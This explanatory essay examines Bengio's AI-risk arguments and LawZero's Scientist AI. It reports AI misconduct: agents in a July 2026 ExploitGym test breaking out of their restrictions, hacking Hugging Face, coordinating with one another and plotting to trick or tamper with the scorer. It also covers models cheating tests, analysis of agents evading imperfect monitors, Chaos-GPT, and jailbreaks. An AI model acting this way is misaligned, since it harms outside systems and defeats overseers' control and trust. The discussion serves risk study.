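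The threshold also applies to each action separately. Suppose people set it at one in a million and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each exactly at the limit. They should expect a major harm about every hundred days. A society with millions of agents would need a far lower threshold, or a way to account for the combined risk of many actions.

Bengio argues that more computing power should make this design safer, because larger networks trained for longer come closer to the correct Bayesian answers. He expects the opposite for agents, since a stronger agent is better at exploiting whatever its makers got wrong. However, more computing power can't make up for missing data or a bad prior.

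### Whether a tool can stay a tool

This dispute is older than Bengio's proposal. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI might work like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to its user. He called this a tool AI. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents. He argued that agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for a slow human to act on their output, and that they become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

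Bengio could hardly deny these two advantages, since his account of selection relies on them. But Bengio and colleagues dispute part of the point about learning. They argue that a system can design good experiments without being an agent, by estimating how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty about which of its theories is right. People could then carry out the best one. This may work well in medicine, where an experiment takes months and a few hours of human attention add little delay, but it would be useless for defending a computer network against an attack that unfolds in milliseconds.

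There will be demand for AI agents even if Bengio's proposed AI Scientist succeeds. Bengio concedes that restraining these agents is a "primarily political and legal" problem, and he doubts that the current world order can coordinate well enough to do it. He first suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their makers prove them safe.

In his essay of 22 May, Bengio wrote that banning AI systems with autonomy and agency, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4", would be a good start. Such a ban would have been narrower than the pause he had called for in March, because companies could have kept building stronger models as long as those models did not act.

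The narrower rule would have been harder to enforce. Inspectors can find the large data centre needed to train a leading model, but a customer can write the loop around the model at home, as a short program. Regulators would therefore have to make AI companies monitor their customers, and even that would not work for models that anyone can download. Bengio hoped that rival powers would agree to a treaty because a rogue AI would threaten all of them, as the fear of nuclear war had brought the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate. But those two could count each other's missiles from satellites, which cannot detect whether a model is running in a loop.

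No government adopted the ban. Hemmadi (2025) observed in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that by August 2025 most technology firms were trying to create agents. In 2026, agents supervised by an engineer translated the 500,000-line program described above. The systems Bengio wanted to ban are now part of ordinary commercial work.

### From the proposal to LawZero

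When Bengio and colleagues expanded his proposal in February 2025, under the name Scientist AI, they accepted that others might build agents despite the risks. So they wanted their system to act as a guardrail that checks what other AIs propose to do, as well as to help scientists and support safer research on superintelligence. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a small example of such a guardrail, in which an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Scientist AI predicts the consequences, and a separate layer of software compares these predictions with fixed safety limits before it lets the agent proceed.

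Bengio and colleagues add that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. This makes the plan expensive, because LawZero would have to keep up with the richest companies in the world. According to Hemmadi, LawZero started in June 2025 with 30 million US dollars and had raised over 35 million by August. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources. The Canadian and German funding, which LawZero (2026) describes as a commitment of "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars, followed in September.

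Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present LawZero's main theoretical result so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They ask whether a system trained only to predict could still have hidden goals, and they try to remove two sources of such goals.

A model that learns to imitate human text may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. LawZero therefore wants to rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from claims. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the mayor said that the bridge is safe", which is true even if the bridge is unsafe. The safety of the bridge becomes a separate statement, and LawZero's system, the Predictor, has to estimate the probability that it is true. People can then ask the Predictor whether the bridge is safe, whereas an imitator would only predict what a person would say about it.

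The other source is feedback from the world. Suppose an AI predicts bank failures, the public reads its predictions, and its trainers reward it for those that come true. It could raise its score by predicting that a sound bank will fail, because frightened customers would withdraw their money and the bank would collapse. Training would favour versions that did this, even though no one had given them the goal of ruining banks. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding or selecting it for what happens after people use its predictions. They call this consequence-invariance.

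They then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a given harm above a set limit even behind its guardrail. The argument sorts all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in the same band make equally large errors on the training objective:

- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.
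- The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R.

If, for example, one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting one is at most one in a million. The bands matter because rarity alone is not reassuring. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them. The risk depends on whether training favors a dangerous Predictor over an equally accurate harmless one.

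Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a disaster of the kind they consider would require the Predictor to underestimate the risk repeatedly, in coordinated ways. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C. The formula mostly restates the problem, since C is by definition the thing one would worry about, but it is useful for specifying what LawZero would have to show about a real system. LawZero also has to build the tool that rewrites the data, for which the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm.

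Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from the guarantee, including misuse by people, harm from honest mistakes, and unsafe agents that people build around the Predictor. The last of these includes the problem that Auto-GPT raised in 2023. LawZero still addresses it with a guardrail, which now compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of staying silent and withholds the answer if answering would add too much risk. This improves on a fixed threshold, which would block every treatment for a patient who is likely to die whatever the doctors do.

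### LeCun's objection

In February 2026 Bengio argued at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal. LeCun disagreed with the whole premise in a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that language models are unsafe, but said this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He proposed "objective-driven AI", which can only fulfil the goals people give it, within built-in safety guardrails.

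Some of this disagreement is about the word "objective". The Predictor has an objective in the sense that its training reduces a measure of error. Bengio and colleagues had already distinguished this from a goal. A chess program prefers winning to other outcomes, but a program that learns to report the probability of rain has no preference between rain and sunshine, unless its makers penalise one kind of mistake more than the other. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared such a predictor to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any result. LeCun may mean only that every system needs a training objective, which Bengio can accept. Weather forecasts are a counterexample to the stronger claim that a useful system must prefer some outcomes to others.

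LeCun's argument is stronger if "useful" means getting things done. Someone has to give an AI a goal before it can book a train or repair a program, and Bengio and colleagues put that goal in ordinary code around the Predictor, where people can inspect it. So LeCun and Bengio both arrive at a system that pursues a stated goal inside guardrails, and they also agree that imitating humans is dangerous.

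LeCun and Bengio differ on how to make the guardrails. LeCun wants a system that cannot violate its constraints, but engineers still have to write constraints that cover everything people care about. Bengio described this problem to the senators as an incomplete contract, and a machine that obeys such a contract perfectly will also follow its loopholes. Bengio wants a system that estimates the probability of harm and is cautious when the meaning of an instruction is unclear. This system would handle unforeseen cases better if its estimates were good, but LawZero has yet to demonstrate that with a powerful model.

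Investors have given LeCun more than they gave Bengio. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised 1.03 billion US dollars before it was three months old. But both designs depend on the intentions of whoever runs them, because a person who controls the goal and the guardrails can write a murderous goal and leave out the guardrails.

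## People who give an AI a destructive goal

Bengio considers one route to a rogue AI both the simplest to understand and the fastest. Someone with access to a capable autonomous AI tells it to kill a large part of humanity, and it tries. Bengio discusses this in his essay of 22 May 2023 under the heading "Genocidal Humans". The scenario has four conditions:

- Researchers know how to build a superhuman AI that can act on its own.
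- Many people can get hold of the recipe or of a finished model.
- The AI accepts goals in ordinary language, so setting one takes no technical skill.
- At least one person with access wants mass death.

In this scenario, the AI understands a destructive instruction and follows it without malfunctioning. Someone who doubts that machines could ever develop their own aims can therefore still accept it. Bengio writes that this scenario alone would justify massive investment in policy and research.

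The motives Bengio lists, which are behind much ordinary violence, include anger over injustice, hatred rooted in racism, conspiracy theories or cults, sociopathy, and psychotic episodes. When the sceptic in his FAQ asks why anyone in their right mind would give an AI a destructive goal, Bengio points to genocides and to leaders who started wars that killed many of their own people. Such people have never destroyed humanity, partly because they are rare and partly because they lack the means. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. Bengio doesn't mention that a person driven by rage or delusion may also be bad at carrying out a long and complicated plan. An AI that could do the planning might remove that protection.

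Bengio contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes huge capital, expertise and material that governments guard, and the bomb destroys one city or region. Anyone can download software, usually without a licence, and copies cost almost nothing. An AI could also search for whatever method would do the most harm.

The contrast is weaker while a technology is new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts that Bengio chaired, says that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which no lone murderer can pay. But running a finished model is far cheaper, so cost is less of a barrier if the developer publishes the model or thieves steal it. As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft, though research suggests that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

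Chaos-GPT, the Auto-GPT agent mentioned above, shows how easy it is to give an AI a destructive goal. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave it a short list of aims in plain English, including the destruction of humanity. It searched the web for the most powerful nuclear weapons, tried to recruit a second AI agent, which declined, and posted threats on Twitter. Bengio says it illustrated the point "as a joke for now" and asks what the same instruction might do in 5 or 10 years. The user probably acted out of amusement rather than hatred. Bengio's list of motives doesn't include amusement, but a prank using a superdangerous AI could be as deadly as a malicious plot.

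### People who want AI to replace humanity

In his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Bengio added that people who may not hate anyone could also give an AI a destructive goal. He said the simplest way to lose control of an AI would be for someone to instruct a powerful autonomous system to make self-preservation its primary goal. He also reported that some AI researchers had publicly said they would like super-capable AIs to replace humanity, arguing that intelligence is the supreme value and that the change would be a natural succession. Bengio thinks intentionally working to bring about this replacement should be a crime.

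These people would be harder to guard against than the genocidal human of the May essay. They already work in AI, so a licence that tests for competence would not keep them out. Their instruction also sounds harmless, so a filter for violent requests that would catch "destroy humanity" could easily miss "make sure that you keep running".

Someone can believe that AI should succeed humanity without trying to bring it about, and may imagine a peaceful handover over centuries. A law of the kind Bengio wants would have to punish giving a dangerous system such an instruction, without punishing the opinion. It would also have to distinguish this act from ordinary engineering, because companies have good reasons to build software that recovers from crashes and stays online.

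### Why alignment with the user does not help

If alignment means that an AI does what its user intends, a perfectly aligned AI would help a murderer commit murder. Better alignment of this kind makes the scenario more dangerous, because an AI that often misunderstood its instructions would probably fail to carry out the plan.

In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio distinguishes an AI's goals from its ability to achieve them. Someone could make a system that summarises reports produce disinformation just by changing its instructions. He adds that people without expertise had already got GPT-4 to give advice on designing dangerous pathogens.

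Developers therefore also try to align their models with society by training them to decline harmful requests and by filtering both requests and answers. These measures did not reassure Bengio in 2023. Within months of ChatGPT's release, users had found prompts that bypassed its restrictions, a practice known as jailbreaking. Researchers had also spent a few hundred dollars to remove the protections from Llama 2, which Meta had published for anyone to download.

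AI researchers routinely change a learning machine's goals. This counts against the sceptic in the FAQ, who suggests that intelligence and goals may be inseparable, in which case nobody could give an AI a goal that contradicts its basic instruction not to harm people. Bengio grants that people cannot easily discard some goals, such as compassion, but a minority do ignore their compassion. Anyone who can retrain a model can decide what it refuses, just as its developer can.

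The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attempts to get around AI safeguards succeed less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Such failures may be tolerable when each does little harm, but in Bengio's scenario a single one could be catastrophic.

### What criminals and states have done with AI

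The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI to break into computers. Sellers on underground markets offer ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that an attacker, allegedly a group backed by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio cited the case in a February 2026 interview with the news site Transformer and said that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them.

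The case confirms that people with bad intentions can get a leading company's agent to work for them. But spies want secrets and extortionists want money, and both need a world in which computers and banks still work. Their restraint is poor evidence of how someone who wants to destroy that world would act, and their existence does not show that many people want to destroy it.

It is less clear whether AI has made cyberattacks more common or more harmful. Attacks that used ransomware or destroyed data rose by 87 percent in one industry count, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that AI's contribution was limited and probably secondary to other causes. The case for AI's influence is stronger for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money.

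By December 2025 nobody had reported an AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish without human help. AI agents lost track of long operations and often could not recover from simple errors. The same weakness made Auto-GPT useless in 2023, and models have improved considerably since then. But the AI that found the security flaws in Linux also drafted the repairs, so greater skill at hacking does not automatically favour the attacker.

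### Whether AI helps beginners in biology

Most research on mass killing concerns biology, because a pathogen can spread without further help from the attacker. In July 2023, Bengio described to senators an AI that orders biological materials online and hires people who don't know what they are contributing to. Researchers can't let volunteers make weapons, so they study harmless tasks that require similar skills.

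*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 beginners in biology on computer-based work only. Of these, 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Participants worked on eight sets of difficult problems with or without access to several leading language models, and both groups could search the internet.

Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but they had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that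 an AI acting alone might be more dangerous than a person using one.

Laboratory work was different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial with 153 beginners in the summer of 2025. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models of the time, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks.

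Only 4 of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded and 55.3 percent of those without, though chance could explain that difference. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

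This result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of people without models and 40 percent of those with them to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

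In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later went through the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and put part of the blame on bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them by hand. Only 29 people in the group with models used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) finished the task. The original analysis had made manual skill look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

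If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

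Even a large effect would not mean that a beginner could cause a pandemic. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to get the laboratory and materials, do the full work and combine the tasks, all in secret, and would need a pathogen that spreads despite vaccines, quarantine and other defences.

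Trials with beginners measure how much an AI helps an unskilled person, which is a weaker capability than the one Bengio fears. The genocidal human in his scenario leaves the whole task to an AI that outperforms experts and can hire skilled people, so the human's own lack of skill would hardly matter. The intrusion of November 2025 is a closer match because the AI did most of the work, although people chose the targets and made the critical decisions. AI already helps attackers substantially with work on a computer. It gave beginners little help in the laboratory in 2025 and probably gives them more now. Nobody has shown that any existing AI could carry out a plan to kill a large part of humanity.

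### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this danger in general terms in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which Bengio's essay cites. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion from a few household materials. Governments could hardly have banned the materials, and somebody would eventually have destroyed a city.

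The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless certain conditions change. Governments have a limited ability to prevent crimes and to solve global problems together. People also have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Under these conditions, the public recipe for a rogue AI that Bengio considers would be a "black ball", meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

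Bostrom examines watching everyone all the time as one response. In his illustration, each person wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He presents this as what it might take to survive an extreme case, and he acknowledges the danger of tyranny. Bengio summarises the idea more harshly than Bostrom presents it, as a "global dictatorship with second-by-second surveillance".

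Bengio objects that such a government would care more about keeping its power than about preventing an AI catastrophe. In the FAQ he adds that, without checks and balances, the people in power might come to believe they would be safe from any accident with AI. This is a good argument against trusting such a government with its own AI systems, but a weaker argument that surveillance would fail to stop a private citizen, because a regime that wants to keep its power has good reason to catch people who are planning mass murder.

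Bengio accepts some monitoring. Democracies already regulate weapons, watch large flows of money and control nuclear material without becoming police states, and he thinks they could oversee dangerous AI work similarly. He would also require people to register in person for any internet account that lets them act online, which would end much online anonymity. Such oversight can work while the dangerous activity needs rare materials or large data centres, but not in Bostrom's extreme case, where one person can do everything at home. Bengio's answer therefore depends on preventing that case.

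### Restricting access and reducing hatred

Access to powerful AI is the first of the four factors that Bengio asked senators to control. He compares such systems to passenger jets, which very few people may fly, and only after others have checked their skill and trustworthiness. He proposed licences for people and companies that work with the most capable systems, and automatic screening of requests for signs of terrorism. When a new system is much stronger than anything before it, a committee rather than one person should decide what to ask it in the first tests. Restrictions would apply only to systems that nobody has shown to be safe. He expects that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of a thousand would reduce the risk almost as much.

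Bengio's other remedy is to reduce the number of people who want mass death. In the May essay, he calls for enough food and health care for everyone, far less inequality, mental health care in every country, and schools that teach compassion and critical thinking. He also wants to abolish war and the need for armies.

These reforms would be worthwhile even without any threat from AI, but they are poorly suited to preventing this scenario. Bengio argues that one malicious person is enough, and even a much kinder world would probably contain a few people who want to destroy it. The reforms would also take generations, while he expects superhuman AI within 5 to 20 years. They would help most if combined with restricted access, since a small group of licence holders drawn from a less hateful population might contain nobody who wants mass death.

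### The dispute over open models

Bengio's plan conflicts with a tradition of openness in AI research that he shared for most of his career. Many developers publish a model's weights (its parameters), so anyone can run or change the model on their own computers. The objections in the FAQ are that secrecy would harm science and democracy, that it would slow the development of good AI that could help fight rogue AI, and that governments would not accept systems whose design they cannot see.

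The case for openness has become more concrete since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open weights let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let outside researchers look for flaws. Bengio also worries about the dangers of a few companies owning all the capable AI.

Bengio replies by quoting Hinton: "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" He would keep most AI open and withhold only the large general systems that people could turn into weapons. Governments could inspect these systems without publishing them. He accepts that secrecy would slow researchers down, but thinks rogue groups would probably have less money and fewer leading scientists. He would like neutral international organisations to develop the most powerful systems, and he told the Senate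 forum that a regulator should decide whether a company may publish such a system.

Hinton's comparison assumes that the model is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, which is what the two sides disagree about. Bengio's argument that publication cannot be undone is stronger. A company can repair a model that runs on its own servers or cut off a user who abuses it, but not once people have downloaded the weights. A regulator can therefore correct the mistake of keeping a safe model closed, but not the mistake of allowing the release of a dangerous one.

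A possible middle way is for developers to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which this protected a model against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. The method works better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour, and it may make the model less useful to legitimate researchers. A survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

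In 2026 the US government began to restrict access to some closed models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked Anthropic to limit access to two models because of their hacking abilities. The government later asked OpenAI to show GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners while it assessed the model's abilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. This delay for testing was a much weaker restriction than the permanent licences Bengio proposed.

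How much such a delay achieves depends on how soon an open model catches up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that open models were up to about a year behind closed ones in late 2025, and that the lag had shrunk since January of that year. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, governments may have a year or less to prepare before anyone can download something similar. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so the United States could not prevent this by regulating only its own companies.

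## Ordinary goals that lead to harmful subgoals

In his essay of 22 May 2023, Bengio describes how an AI could cause harm even when the people with access to it mean well. Someone gives the AI an acceptable goal, the AI forms subgoals to reach it, and one of those subgoals is catastrophic. Bengio calls this a "broader and less well understood" set of circumstances than deliberate destruction. Restricting access to powerful AI keeps it away from murderers but does not prevent this kind of harm.

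### Three examples from the May essay

Bengio gives three examples of how ordinary goals can lead to harmful subgoals: an AI that works on the climate, one that fights a cyberwar, and one that seeks more computing power.

| | Climate | Cyberwar | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Fix climate change | Destroy the enemy's computer systems | Almost any goal |
| Subgoal | Reduce the number of people | Gain experience and data, and overcome the people in the way | Gain computing power |
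| Missing constraint | A clear statement of what counts as harm | A limit on what the AI may do to people | A limit on the resources it may use |
| Harm | A designed virus kills much of humanity | The AI acts against people in ways its commanders never intended | The AI turns most of the planet into computers, which could destroy humanity |

Suppose the climate AI scores each plan by how much carbon dioxide people would emit under it, without counting deaths. A virus that killed most people would score better than solar panels, because it would reduce emissions within months, while solar panels would reduce them slowly. Bengio's AI may have been instructed to avoid harm, since he blames instructions that "were not clear enough on what harm meant". For example, an instruction to prevent deaths from climate change would not cover deaths from other causes.

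The result also depends on how success is measured. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so ending emissions would roughly halt the warming without reversing it. An AI told to restore the temperatures of 1850 would also have to remove the gas, and it might need people to build the equipment. Rewording the goal could therefore make the virus useless, although it might lead the AI to another harmful plan.

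In the military example, the AI's goal is already violent, but only towards machines. Engineers repair damaged networks, so an AI ordered to keep a network out of action has a reason to stop the engineers. A human officer given the same order would know, even if the order didn't mention it, that the laws of war protect most civilians, and would fear a trial for ignoring them.

The computing example doesn't depend on a particular goal, because more computing power helps with nearly everything. (Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips has the same form.) Even a modest goal may not prevent an AI from seeking more computing power. Suppose someone asks an AI for the answer to one hard calculation, and the AI tries to maximize the probability that its answer is correct. If each recheck removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, three rechecks reduce a doubt of 10 percent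 to 0.01 percent. That is probably enough for the person who asked, but a fourth recheck would still raise the probability slightly, so the AI has a reason to use another thousand computers if nothing in its goal counts against it.

A goal that let the AI stop at 99 percent would remove this reason, so the example depends on a system that maximises something without limit. It also assumes an AI powerful enough to overcome every government on Earth. The other two examples require a less powerful AI but a more specific mistake.

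### Gaps in the contract

In his testimony to the Senate, Bengio compared writing a goal for an AI with writing a contract, and pointed out that the 2016 Nobel Prize in Economics was awarded for work on contracts. One winner, Oliver Hart, found that when a contract can't cover every case, much depends on who has the right to decide the cases it leaves open. The other, Bengt Holmström, showed that paying people for what is easy to measure can draw their effort away from what is hard to measure.

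Ordinary contracts work despite their gaps because laws and customs fill many of them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this to AI in a 2018 paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because the worker knows what employers expect and might have to pay for the damage. A machine rewarded only for moving boxes has neither reason to avoid the vase.

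When a company exploits a loophole in a contract, the other party usually loses money and writes a better contract next time. Bengio told senators that people tend to fix loopholes only after someone has exploited them. An omission in a powerful AI's goal might cause irreparable harm before anyone could correct it, so people may have only a few chances to get the goal right.

Gaps in an objective become more dangerous as a system becomes more capable, for a mathematical reason that Stuart Russell gave in 2014. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, an AI on an island with 100 hectares of farmland might earn one point for every hectare it converts to forest, which stores carbon, with no points for food. A weak system that persuades farmers to convert 5 hectares does some good. A system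 able to convert all 100 hectares starves the island and earns the maximum score. Adding food to the score would fix this, but the score might still omit the water supply.

The terms that people do include in a goal can also fail. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Exam results reflect what pupils know until schools start to teach only what the exam covers. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a similar criticism of AI companies in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026). He argues that reinforcement learning relentlessly optimizes imperfect measures, such as users' approval and the share of tasks completed, and that this leads to cheating and flattery. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields such as legal work. This would leave fewer things for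 a goal to omit, but companies would have to give up the general-purpose agents they want to sell.

Russell uses gorillas to explain why an AI could do great harm without hating anyone. Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but humans became more capable, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Loggers and farmers cleared the forests for timber and food, without any wish to hurt gorillas. The analogy shows how a difference in ability can make one species dependent on another's goals. It is less useful for understanding what an AI's goals would be, because engineers train AI, whereas gorillas had no influence on what humans want. People have also begun to protect mountain gorillas, whose numbers have risen above 1,000, but the gorillas could do nothing to bring about that decision.

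### Whether a clever AI would know what people meant

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to such stories in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He finds it implausible that an AI smart enough to take over the world would cause havoc by misunderstanding a simple request. By his reasoning, an AI that could design a deadly virus would surely know that anyone asking for a solution to climate change wants humanity to survive.

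In his testimony, Bengio argues that a misaligned AI could understand what people want without wanting to do it, and so would have no reason to correct its behaviour. A contractor may likewise understand the spirit of a contract and still stick to its letter. A tax lawyer, for instance, knows what legislators meant to tax, which makes it easier to find what they left out.

This shows that an AI could understand people and ignore them, but not that it is likely to. A program for the board game Go would ignore them because its reward depends only on winning. But a language model receives its goal as a sentence and interprets it using what it has learned about people. Developers also train it to do what users mean. Any leading model of 2026 can recognise that a plague is not an acceptable way to address climate change. The climate example is therefore much less plausible as a story about a misunderstanding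 than it seemed in 2023.

Understanding people's intentions doesn't help an AI when people haven't decided what they want. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would probably cool the planet within a year or two, but it might also reduce rainfall in some countries. A model can't infer from a short request how much drought its user would accept, and the farmers affected would have their own views. A climate AI might realistically fail by making a contentious choice like this on a huge scale before anyone had discussed it.

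A language model may also understand an instruction but not follow it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment that gave seven models programming tasks in which an automatic test contradicted the written specification. Five cheated to satisfy the test, in 88 percent of attempts overall. Some justified this by calling the tests "the source of truth". The other two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, followed the specification without being told to.

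The researchers then added one sentence stating which instruction had priority. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. So a single missing term had caused the cheating, and the models followed it once it was added. This is encouraging for cases that people can foresee. However, the researchers could write the sentence because they had built the contradiction into the task themselves, whereas Bengio's contract analogy concerns gaps that nobody has noticed.

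Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains how training could produce a model that breaks a safety rule it understands. Suppose an agent earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking the rule. Training then favours breaking the rule whenever doing so earns more reward on average. Bengio's May essay describes companies making the same trade-off when they pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than they gain.

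For example, let success earn 1 point and a detected violation cost 5 points. An agent that keeps the rule succeeds 20 percent of the time and earns 0.2 points on average. An agent that breaks it succeeds 90 percent of the time:

- If the monitor catches 20 percent of violations, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.1 points, so keeping it pays better.
- If the agent gets better at hiding and the monitor catches only 10 percent, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points, twice as much as keeping it.

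More training can therefore make such an agent less safe. The incentive to break a rule is strongest when the agent cannot do the task honestly, because following the rule then brings no reward. Developers can separately train the model to obey safety rules, but Baum warns that a model that can distinguish this training from its other tasks may learn to obey only during the safety training.

### The incidents of July 2026

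Baum's example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked a company while trying to pass a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a particular program and retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. They got around these restrictions, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, this was the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

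OpenAI first explained the agents' attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to get the answers to ExploitGym. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, quote the company's 21 July statement that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, then investigated independently and found a more complicated motive. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents had found a way to get the flag for any task within four hours. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer might reject a flag if they had obviously cheated to get it. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it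 or tamper with it.

By then, a request to exploit one program had led to a chain of subgoals:

1. Get the flag by any means.
2. Make it look as if the agent had earned the flag honestly.
3. Find out what the scorer checks.
4. Break into outside computers that might hold this information.
5. Collect access and passwords that might be useful to other agents.

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some deliberately ended their own attempts so that the others could learn from how the scorer responded. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, and roughly 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

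OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also took full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. It also did not help the agents cheat. Most of them already had everything they needed, because OpenAI's scorer, unlike the published version, did not check how an agent had found its flag.

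Some agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added that its goal was a solution. Another wrote that it should not harm outside systems and paused, but continued after a different agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". The climate AI in Bengio's example does harm because its instructions are unclear, but the agents that went ahead could state the limit they were about to cross. They resemble the contractor who understands the spirit of the contract and breaks it anyway.

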